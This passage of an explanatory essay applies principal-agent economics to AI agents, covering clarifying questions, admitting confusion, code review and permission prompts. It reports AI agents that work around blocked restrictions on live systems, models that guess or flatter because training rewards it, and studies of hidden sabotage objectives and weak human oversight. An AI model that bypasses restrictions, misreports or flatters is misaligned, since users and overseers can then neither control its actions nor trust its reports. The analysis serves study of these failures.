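| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

The models ranked in the same order on the office tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in fewer than one run in four, down from about four in five. The two experiments used different selections of tasks and may have described the tool differently. A single figure for how often a model asks is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in a new job. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

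Asking questions helped. On the tasks using many tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of cases without questions, 78% with them, and 100% when it had complete instructions. But asking more wasn't always better. Pu and colleagues judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which it asked any. They also found that vague wording could be more dangerous than a missing detail. An agent told to use "the file" may confidently pick one, but it may realise that it needs to ask if the instructions don't mention a file at all.

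### When to ask

The avoidable harm in the decision rule shrinks as the agent commits to an approach. Gulati and colleagues measured this by supplying the missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not the agent had asked. On tasks that used many tools, agents that didn't know the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised their success rate to 78%, almost as high as that of agents that knew it from the start. Learning it three-tenths of the way through raised the rate to only 50%, and learning it after seven-tenths made no difference. Learning which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway.

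Left to themselves, the models that asked put their first question 43% to 50% of the way through the task on average, which is late for a question about the goal. Asking that late may still help. In Gulati and colleagues' results for code repair, agents that learned the goal nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. This contradicts their statement that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each of these results rests on at most a few dozen combinations of model and task, so the exact percentages could easily change.

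Asking everything at the start wouldn't work either, because many gaps become visible only during the work. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. The best time to ask is probably after the agent has looked around and before it has changed anything. The water crews did this when they inspected a site and then called the dispatchers, and the contractor could have done it by opening one box.

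### When an AI agent meets an obstacle

Noticing is easiest when something blocks the agent's way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes how some of its Claude models, when blocked, took unintended actions on real websites and systems. For example, some submitted a sensitive form when they shouldn't have, and others got around a restriction on data. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

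Most of the unintended behaviors that Anthropic disclosed from its Claude evaluations involved what it calls persistence, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. When a model couldn't finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. A water crew that met an obstacle would usually have handed the job back.

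The form submissions look more like cases where an agent fails to notice a gap in its instructions. In one case, the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

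Clearer instructions would probably help less with a model that has already encountered a restriction and worked around it. It may believe that the user cares more about the result than the restriction, which would be a misunderstanding. Or its training may have rewarded finishing so strongly that it pursues completion for its own sake, which is closer to a conflict of interest. The published cases don't show which explanation is correct. They also don't show how often agents stop when they should, because Anthropic was reporting failures. Its usage data show that its coding agent does pause to ask during ordinary work.

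Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Like a hospital trigger, this doesn't rely on the agent to doubt itself. But it also prevents much harmless work, and few customers would accept it for an agent that books their travel.

Developers could also reward agents for stopping when they are unsure. A crew at the water utility could hand back a job and still have done its work properly, but an agent that earns credit only for finished tasks gets none for doing the same. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard tests give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question. In a training experiment, they rewarded an open model, Qwen3 32B, for each question that addressed a real gap and penalised it slightly for each useless one. The model became better at both asking questions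 and completing the work on tasks it hadn't seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had apparently learned something more general than a list of things to ask about. But trainers can reward only questions about gaps they have already identified, and it is unclear how far the skill would extend to something like the tax records, which neither the manager nor the contractor thought to mention.

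## Career concerns, professional duties and the admission of confusion

Under the rule for when to ask, an agent weighs the harm an answer would prevent against the disruption to the principal. A human agent must also consider their reputation. If the contractor rings to ask what the boxes are, the manager may wonder why an experienced contractor needs help emptying a room, and may hire someone else next time.

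### Holmström's model

The economist Bengt Holmström published the standard model of career concerns in 1982, and a journal reprinted it as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In each period,

output = ability + effort + noise

Nobody, including the agent, knows the agent's ability. Employers see output but not effort. They estimate ability from past output and pay what they expect the agent to produce, so the agent works hard to raise that estimate, even without a bonus.

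Employers see this coming. They subtract the effort they expect and then update:

new estimate = (1−k) × old estimate + k × (output − expected effort)

The weight k is between 0 and 1, and is larger when ability is uncertain and output isn't very noisy. If the old estimate is 50, k is one half, expected effort is 10 and output is 70, the new estimate is 55. The agent can't fool employers on average, because they have already allowed for the effort. But slacking off by 4 would lower the estimate by 2, which would reduce future pay. If ability never changes, k shrinks as the record grows, so the incentive to work hard is strongest early in a career. In this example, k falls to one eleventh by the tenth job. In a corrigendum, Heinsalu (2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the paper and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

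Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm the firm, depending on how closely the agent's gains in reputation match the firm's financial returns. Asking a question can improve the agent's reputation, because the answer improves the finished job, but it can also damage it, because the question is itself evidence about the agent's ability.

### How likely discovery must be before admission pays

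Suppose half of all contractors are able. Able contractors are confused by one job in ten, and the others by four in ten. If every confused contractor admits it, a client who hears an admission should put the chance that the contractor is able at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. A client who hears none should put it at 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

Now let the contractor's future income be proportional to that estimate. One who hides confusion keeps a standing of 60 unless the client finds out, in which case it falls to D. If q is the chance of discovery and A is the standing after an admission, admitting pays when

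q > (60 − A) / (60 − D)

| How others respond | Standing after admission (A) | Standing after discovery (D) | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client treats hidden and admitted confusion alike | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| The client thinks less of someone who hid it | 20 | 5 | 73% |
| Discovery ends the contractor's career | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| Discovery also brings a lawsuit that costs 100 | 20 | −100 | 25% |
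| The client judges admissions leniently | 50 | 5 | 18% |

With these numbers, a threat to the contractor's reputation can't make them honest unless discovery is at least 67% likely. Many misunderstandings are much less likely to be discovered. The surgeon who operated on Susan, the 78-year-old who would have preferred hormone therapy, had almost no chance of being found out.

Questions can also show skill, although the calculation assumes that confusion is a bad sign. If able contractors notice a gap in the instructions in 60% of jobs and the others notice one in only 20%, a client who hears a question about a gap should conclude that the contractor is 75% likely to be one of the able ones. "Are these your only copies of the tax records?" is that sort of question, while "What do you mean by clear out?" probably isn't.

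### Telling the boss what the boss believes

Agents can also protect their standing by agreeing with the principal. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this can happen even in a firm that wants honest advice. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model with an example. A boss wants to know the cost of refitting the storage room. An employee can work to estimate it, and the boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody learns the true cost, the boss can judge the employee's effort only by comparing the two estimates. Careful work tends to bring them closer, so the boss rewards the employee for an estimate close to the boss's own.

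The trouble starts when the employee can find out what the boss thinks. If the employee's research points to $60,000 but the employee knows the boss expects $40,000, the employee does better by reporting less than $60,000. The boss then gets back part of their own guess and may mistake it for confirmation. Prendergast found that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that the problem is likely to make decision-making more centralised.

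Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagree that firms must choose between effort and honesty, and show that an optimally designed "integrity contract" can secure both. In their model, a boss should hide their opinion until the employee has reported. The blog post objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, and suggests they do this partly because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

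Conformity can help prevent misunderstandings about what the boss wants, because it leads employees to study the boss's opinions. It does harm when the boss is wrong about a fact. For example, a manager who calls the boxes "all junk" gives the contractor a reason not to mention the tax stamps on the lids.

### Copying colleagues

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore their own information. In a simple example, half of all managers are able and judge a project correctly 80% of the time, while the rest are right only half the time. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is able. A project has a 60% chance of being good. The first manager judges it good and invests, but the second judges it bad.

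The two judgments cancel out, so the second manager still thinks the project is 60% likely to be good. If it earns 10 when good and loses 20 when bad, investing loses 2 on average, and the manager's investors would want the manager to refuse. But employers who take each decision at face value will rate a manager 62% likely to be able if the decision turns out right and 29% if it turns out wrong. The second manager can expect an average rating of 48% by investing and 42% by refusing, and so copies the first manager and invests.

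Scharfstein and Stein believed that managers would copy each other only if able managers made some of the same mistakes. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that, except in special cases, managers copy each other even when their errors are independent. Agreement between two agents can therefore be weak evidence that either understood the job. A second contractor who sees that the first has marked the boxes as rubbish may do the same, even if he suspects that the label is wrong.

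### Paying for bad news

A principal can try to fix the incentive directly. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies an agent who chooses how hard to work and then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed, which the principal would also like to know. If the principal won't do anything that changes the project's outcome, she can get an honest report without paying extra for it, because the result still shows how hard the agent worked.

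But the main use of a warning is to change the outcome. If an agent earns 100 for success and nothing for failure, one who sees a 20% chance of success can expect to earn 20 by keeping quiet. A principal who cancels projects after a warning must therefore pay at least 20 for that warning. If the payment is 30, every agent who sees less than a 30% chance will come forward. The payment also weakens the incentive to work, because an agent who neglects a project can now give a warning and collect 30, and nobody can tell whether the cancelled project would have failed anyway.

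Levitt and Snyder conclude that an agent who warns early of failure should be paid less than one who succeeds but more than one who fails without warning. The principal should also promise to let some projects continue even though they will probably lose money. Without that promise, agents have less reason to work hard, and the principal may give up on early warnings. An agent on flat pay loses nothing by telling the truth, which Levitt and Snyder think partly explains why firms use weak incentives.

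The contractor who means well would need less persuasion, but would still notice if warnings cost them work.

### What people think of those who ask

People hold back from asking for advice when someone is judging them. Alison Wood Brooks and Francesca Gino describe an experiment with 199 students in *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*, an article for Scientific American. Before taking a short test, each student could message a partner who had supposedly finished it. Of the students paid for correct answers, 73.5% asked for advice, compared with 32.7% of those whose pay depended on how competent the partner thought they were.

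People who worry that asking for advice will make them look incompetent may be wrong. In one experiment, 170 students finished a test and then received a message from a simulated partner who was about to take it. Students rated the partner as more competent if the message asked for advice. Brooks and Gino published the research with Maurice Schweitzer in 2015, and it included five experiments with about 1,500 participants, according to Quartz's *Asking for advice at work makes you seem smart, not stupid*.

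Asking for advice did not always help. People who knew nothing about a subject thought less of someone who asked them about it, and asking about a very easy task neither helped nor hurt. Brooks and Gino think requests for advice work by flattering the adviser. The experiments don't cover a contractor who admits to not understanding a manager's instruction. That admission flatters the manager much less than a request for advice would, and the manager is also paying for the work.

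Gino, one of the researchers on the advice paper, also co-authored four articles that Harvard asked to have retracted in 2023 over concerns about data tampering, as Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'*. She denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The advice paper was not one of the four, but its findings need independent replication more than most.

A study in India provides independent evidence that people avoid asking questions. When the government abolished most of the country's banknotes in 2016, Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2023) told everyone about the new rules in some villages and only a few people in others. They also varied whether villagers knew who had been told. Villagers discussed the rules less and understood them less well when they all knew that everyone had been told than when they all knew that only a few people had. The economists'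 explanation is that asking a basic question looks worse when the whole village knows you have already been given the answer. The contractor is in a similar position after receiving a written instruction.

### Why good teams can report more errors

Admitting an error raises the same worry. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected to find fewer errors in the better-led units, but detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly.

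Edmondson argues that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. The units differed greatly in how they treated people who admitted errors. Harvard Magazine reports that a nurse in a punitive unit described being made to feel "like a two-year-old", while managers in more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, and the better-led units may really have made more errors. Still, a principal shouldn't assume that misunderstandings are rare just because few are reported.

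### Duties to consult and to own up

Professions try to change these incentives with rules. Lawyers and doctors can lose their licences if they are caught concealing confusion, and they may also have to pay damages. Both penalties lower D in the earlier formula, but neither helps much when discovery is very unlikely.

American lawyers also have a duty to consult. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, the client sets the goals, and the lawyer must discuss how to pursue them and explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. This applies even when the lawyer feels sure. A lawyer who wrongly believes that a client wants the largest possible settlement has to describe the plan, and the client can reply that a quick end to the dispute matters more. In 2018 the association issued a formal opinion that lawyers must tell a current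 client if they have made a material error. This duty protects less against misunderstandings than the duty to consult does, because lawyers can report only the errors they notice.

In England, health providers have had a legal duty of candour since 2014. They must tell patients about certain serious safety incidents and apologise. Susan's operation would probably not have qualified, since nothing unexpected happened in it.

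Doctors keep quiet about errors partly because they fear that an admission will lead to a lawsuit. The University of Michigan's health system tested this fear by admitting errors and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway, and the study didn't measure whether individual doctors disclosed more. Still, the results suggest that hospitals can admit errors without a large increase in claims.

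Aviation has gone furthest in reducing the penalties for admitting mistakes. American pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs, so the regulator doesn't receive the reporter's name. Someone who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment, and made it an offence not to report. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Managers also promoted the new system heavily, so immunity can't explain the whole increase, and some of the new reports probably described events that controllers wouldn't have thought worth mentioning before. But an increase of that size is hard to explain unless many controllers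 had been keeping quiet.

### What takes the place of a career for an AI

Training can make a language model behave much like an employee with career concerns, although the model earns no wage and has no future employer to impress. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers then compare versions partly by their test scores, and customers choose between the products. Together, these processes can favour confident answers even if the model has no concern for its reputation.

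Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 on average by guessing and zero by admitting doubt. This matches the top row of the earlier table, where an agent who is found out loses no more than one who admits confusion, so guessing is the better strategy even though the grader catches every error.

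They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should decline. OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
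|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A developer who looked only at the share of correct answers would choose o4-mini, which was wrong nearly three times as often.

Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues gave a model 1 point for each correct answer and subtracted the squared gap between its stated confidence and the result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 60%, but only 0.2 by claiming certainty. On one set of questions, this training cut the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by about 90%, with almost no change in accuracy. But the confidence was about factual answers that a grader could check, and a model that is well calibrated on those could still badly misjudge how well it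 understands its user.

Yes-man behaviour also has a close parallel in AI. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like the boss in Prendergast's theory, users who couldn't check an answer could still reward the model for agreeing with them.

### Training models to own up

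OpenAI has also tried something like confidential reporting. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a model write a separate report after each answer, listing any instructions it had broken. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the answer's score. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which the model followed the rules.

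Training models to admit small errors may make them more honest about larger matters. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit their factual errors. When the researchers later gave the models hidden objectives in sabotage tasks and interrogated them, the trained models were more likely to confess the details, even when instructions pressed them to conceal those objectives.

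Most of this research concerns models that have, in some sense, the information they need to confess. But the contractor who took the tax records to the tip would have reported no mistakes if asked to confess, because as far as they knew they had followed every instruction.

The lawyer's duty to consult looks more promising here because it doesn't depend on doubt or guilt. Before an AI agent destroys anything, a developer could require it to tell its principal what it takes the goal to be and what it is about to destroy. The agent has no pride to protect, and writing the explanation takes it almost no effort, but the principal still has to read the explanation carefully enough to notice the eleven boxes.

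## How many errors human reviewers catch

A manager who reads the contractor's disposal list before the van leaves might still skip over "eleven boxes of old paper". In the earlier formula for expected loss, *d* is the chance that a review catches a misreading in time. Software development provides good evidence about *d*, because a colleague usually reads a programmer's changes before they go into the product, and the mistakes leave a record that researchers can search.

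To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know how many errors there were. They can plant errors themselves, or use later bug reports to identify errors that reviewers missed. The second method leaves out errors that nobody ever notices, so it tends to overstate the detection rate.

### Bugs found and comments about bugs

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain. The well-known 15% figure is a share of comments and doesn't measure what share of defects reviewers catch.

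The share of review comments that identify defects depends on how much else reviewers comment on, so it doesn't show what share of defects they catch. When 15 of 100 comments identify real defects, the detection rate is 75% if the code had 20 defects and 10% if it had 150. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* makes this objection and compares the 15% figure to the share of smokers who get lung cancer, which is also about 15% even though smoking causes most lung cancer.

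*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects that reviewers found at a software company and 371 that students found in a university course. About 75% of them had no effect on what the software visibly did, and mostly made the code harder to understand or change. The programmers had tested their code before the review, which had probably removed many of the bugs that affect how a program runs. The study counted only the defects that reviewers found, so it doesn't show how many they missed.

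Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an older estimate that reviews catch 60% of defects. They also warn that researchers define "defect" so differently that their counts are hard to compare. Counting every untidy name as a defect, for example, gives a much higher total.

### A planted flaw and a warning

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, directly measured how often reviewers catch an error. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each person saw one of two versions, neither of which checked what users typed in.

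In one version, an attacker could use SQL injection, a well-known attack, by typing part of a database command where the program expected an employee number, and the database would run it. In the other version, an employee could buy a negative number of extra holiday days, and the program would pay the employee instead of charging them.

After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

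| | SQL injection | Missing quantity check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

(The paper's text gives 18% for the quantity check in the first review, but its own counts come to 21%.)

Sixty of the 146 reviewers missed the flaw even after being told there was one. After the warning, almost half of those who had overlooked the SQL injection found the flaw, but only 7 of the 52 who had overlooked the quantity check did. Some reviewers said they had been looking for other things, such as good programming style. Others found a different bug that the researchers had planted and mistook it for the security flaw.

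The two flaws have the same cause and much the same remedy, so the difference probably comes from how recognisable they are. Developers learn to spot SQL injection by how it looks. A reviewer has to spot the quantity flaw by thinking about what buying holiday is supposed to do and how somebody might use it differently. The tax records pose a similar problem because a cardboard box doesn't look like a mistake.

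The reviewers didn't know the code and had little at stake beyond a $5 donation to charity, so people may do better on their own projects. But they had a warning, which reviewers rarely get, and most of those with the quantity flaw still missed it.

### Errors that need wider knowledge

Reviewers on a real project show a similar pattern. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that let one through. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source basis of the system that runs Google's Chromebook laptops. Because the researchers collected the two groups separately, 516 out of 890 isn't a detection rate, but comparing the groups can still show which kinds of flaw reviewers tend to catch or miss.

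Reviewers caught all 53 cases in which a programmer had used a function known to be dangerous, which a reader can recognise on sight. They caught nine of the 81 cases of poor input checking, the broad category that includes both of the flaws Braz and colleagues planted. In general, they caught flaws visible in a few lines and missed flaws that required understanding much more of the system. They also missed more when a change touched more directories.

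Surprisingly, reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a flaw, perhaps because they receive harder changes or too many of them. Familiarity with the code seems to help. Czerwonka and colleagues found that programmers considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third look at it.

A misunderstanding is harder to catch than any of these flaws. Reviewers can only compare the work with their own idea of what it should be. If the manager sends the disposal list to another contractor who also assumes that old paper is rubbish, the second contractor will approve it, however slowly they read it.

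*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test of AI reviewers. Each of five short functions contained one planted bug, and the reviewers had no written specification. The detection rate for a function ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on how much the code revealed about its purpose. One function estimated a rate by the wrong method. In all five reviews of it, the AI raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct. Five functions are too few to give a reliable average, but it makes sense that the AI missed this bug, because nothing in the code showed which method the customer wanted.

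The best reviewer for the disposal list is therefore someone who knows something the contractor doesn't, such as the firm's accountant. The manager may be a poor choice. A manager who took over two months ago and knows nothing about the boxes will approve the list because it matches what they had in mind.

### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses half the errors, a firm can add another. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out when this helps in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. In their model, a reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, p₂. Reviewers tell each other only whether they approve. If two reviewers judge independently and both must approve, good projects get through with probability p₁² and bad ones with probability p₂². If one approval is enough, the probabilities are p₁(2−p₁) and p₂(2−p₂), so more projects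 of both kinds get through than with one reviewer.

Suppose each reviewer stops half of all misread plans but also rejects one sound plan in ten. If two reviewers must both approve a plan, they stop 75% of the misread plans and reject 19% of the sound ones. The table extends this to more reviewers, assuming, as in the earlier example, that one plan in five is misread and does 100 units of harm if it goes ahead, while each sound plan is worth 10 units.

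| Reviewers who must all approve | Misread plans stopped | Sound plans rejected | Average value per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −12.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | −2.8 |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 57% | 3.4 |

Beyond five reviewers, the firm loses more from rejecting good work than it gains from stopping bad work, even if reviews cost nothing.

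A second opinion matters only when the two reviewers disagree, so its value depends on whether the plans that divide them are worth accepting on average. Let *a* be the share of plans that are sound, x₁ the gain from a sound plan and x₂ the loss from a misread one. Requiring a second approval pays, before counting the reviewer's time, when

(1−a) · x₂ · p₂(1−p₂) > a · x₁ · p₁(1−p₁)

With the figures above, the left side is 5 and the right side is 0.72. If a misread plan caused a loss of only 10 units, the left side would fall to 0.5 and the second reviewer would do more harm than good.

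Rejections are final in the model, which exaggerates the harm done by false alarms. In practice, a manager who wrongly rejects the contractor's list can talk to the contractor and approve it an hour later. Sah and Stiglitz also show that a firm can partly escape the trade-off by sending plans that one pair of reviewers rejects to another pair. With the same figures, 96% of sound plans and 44% of misread ones would then get through, both better than with a single reviewer. Only the cost of the reviews keeps a firm from adding enough of these layers to make screening nearly perfect.

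These results assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If their verdicts on misread plans have a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers stop 62.5% of those plans instead of 75%. If the correlation is 1, the second reviewer stops no misread plans that the first one missed.

Reviewers' misses are correlated partly because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. The reviewers in the holiday experiment would catch about 43% of an even mixture of the two flaws. If their misses were independent, two reviewers would catch 68% between them. But a random pair would catch only 63%, because both are likely to overlook the quantity flaw.

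Reviewers can be much worse at catching misunderstandings. Sah and Stiglitz's argument for near-perfect screening only works if reviewers approve bad projects less often than good ones. If none of the reviewers knows that the boxes contain tax records, they will approve a plan to dump them as readily as a plan to dump broken chairs, and adding more layers of review will not help.

### Reviewing more than people can read

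AI agents produce code much faster than people do, and somebody has to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

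| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but the total had tripled, so people reviewed more than twice as many as before. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give and simply approved the rest. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, so the smaller share of reviews with comments is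 only indirect evidence that people read less closely.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that reversals don't capture every defect or outage. Reversals are particularly poor evidence about misunderstandings, because someone has to notice that a feature isn't what the customer wanted before anyone will remove it. The company also had unusually generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may not see the same changes.

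A firm with so little attention available can skim everything, read only a sample carefully, or have a machine do the reading, which is mostly what this company did.

### How well AI reviewers do

Estimates of how many bugs AI reviewers catch vary widely. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI systems review 174 code changes that had each introduced a known bug. The best system found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by its comments would mistakenly think it a good reviewer. People make the same mistake with the 15% figure from Microsoft.

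Newer models do much better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 1,000 changes to open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 named the known bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. This test and the earlier one used different bugs, so better models explain only part of the rise from a third to 71.9%.

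Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, and 64.2% of those found only after the change was merged. The second figure suggests that AI reviewers often catch what people miss. If so, a person and an AI could be closer to the independent reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model than two people would be. But an AI reviewing code written by the same model might share more of the writer's errors.

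Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. AI reviewers' results were also up to 25.5% lower on one large company's private code, where many of the bugs could be confirmed only by someone who knew more about the project than the code change showed.

Errors that look right are even harder to catch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 fixes had passed the standard tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter check. Each model reviewed every fix at three levels of effort. The most careful setting accepted 45% of the wrong fixes, and the least careful accepted 78%. Across all nine combinations of model and effort level, the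 models rejected 41% of the wrong fixes and 9% of the correct ones, which is close to the rates for the imaginary reviewer in the table above.

Some of these misses may not be the reviewers' fault. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the written request may not have required what the stricter check tested. That check drew on the fix Django's developers adopted, so it could test for things they wanted that were not in the request. A reviewer who had only the request could not reliably tell that such a fix was wrong. Someone reviewing the contractor's work against the instruction "clear out the old storage room" has the same problem.

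AI reviewers seem weakest where the standard is mostly unwritten. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports a test on the instruction files that developers write to tell AI agents how to work on a project. Three AI reviewers with access to the whole project raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. They did slightly better at spotting outdated instructions, which they could compare with the current code. Yang and colleagues warn that human comments are an imperfect standard, since an AI may find real problems that people overlooked, but the result is still poor.

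*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that firms should stop asking people to review AI-written code because human review provides "no genuine assurance" and can't keep up. The software company's experience supports the point about speed. The claim about assurance is too strong, since 65% of reviewers in the holiday experiment found the SQL injection on a first reading. The case for replacing people is fairly strong for bugs that any expert would recognise, but much weaker for misunderstandings, where the useful reviewer is whoever knows what the customer wanted. That is still usually a person.

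### Approving commands one at a time

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command on the user's computer. Users soon approve almost every request, so asking at each step may be no safer than a review at the end.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

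Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published these figures to explain why it was making it the default. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check blocks harmless ones. But ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, and a fall from 17% to 5% within a session is what you would expect if people stop reading them.

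Lowering the detection rate in the earlier calculation from 50% to 13.6% raises the expected loss per task from 1 unit to 1.7 units, or from 5 to 8.6 if nothing can be undone.

Keeping the person as a second reviewer would have added very little. The automated check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of them, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands the check blocked. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. A second reviewer is less useful when both reviewers tend to miss the same commands.

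Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for a whole job, compared with 3% of requests for a single permission. These figures don't measure how many errors users catch, because most single commands are probably harmless and users may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Still, a plan is a much better place to catch a misunderstanding. A request to delete a folder shows the user only a command, which may be normal. A plan that includes "delete the old scans, since nobody needs them" also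 shows what the agent believes, which the user may know is false.

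## Auditing a sample of the work

A user can read the plan for one job, but an organisation that hands out thousands of jobs can't read every plan closely. Many audit instead, examining a small part of the work and drawing conclusions about the rest.

Suppose the contractor's next client is bigger, a bank with a warehouse of old files. The contractor marks a million boxes for shredding, and the bank opens some of them before the shredding starts.

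### How many boxes to open

If a share p of the boxes are wrongly marked, a box picked at random is correctly marked with probability 1−p. The chance that n boxes are all correct is (1−p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one wrong box is

1 − (1−p)^n
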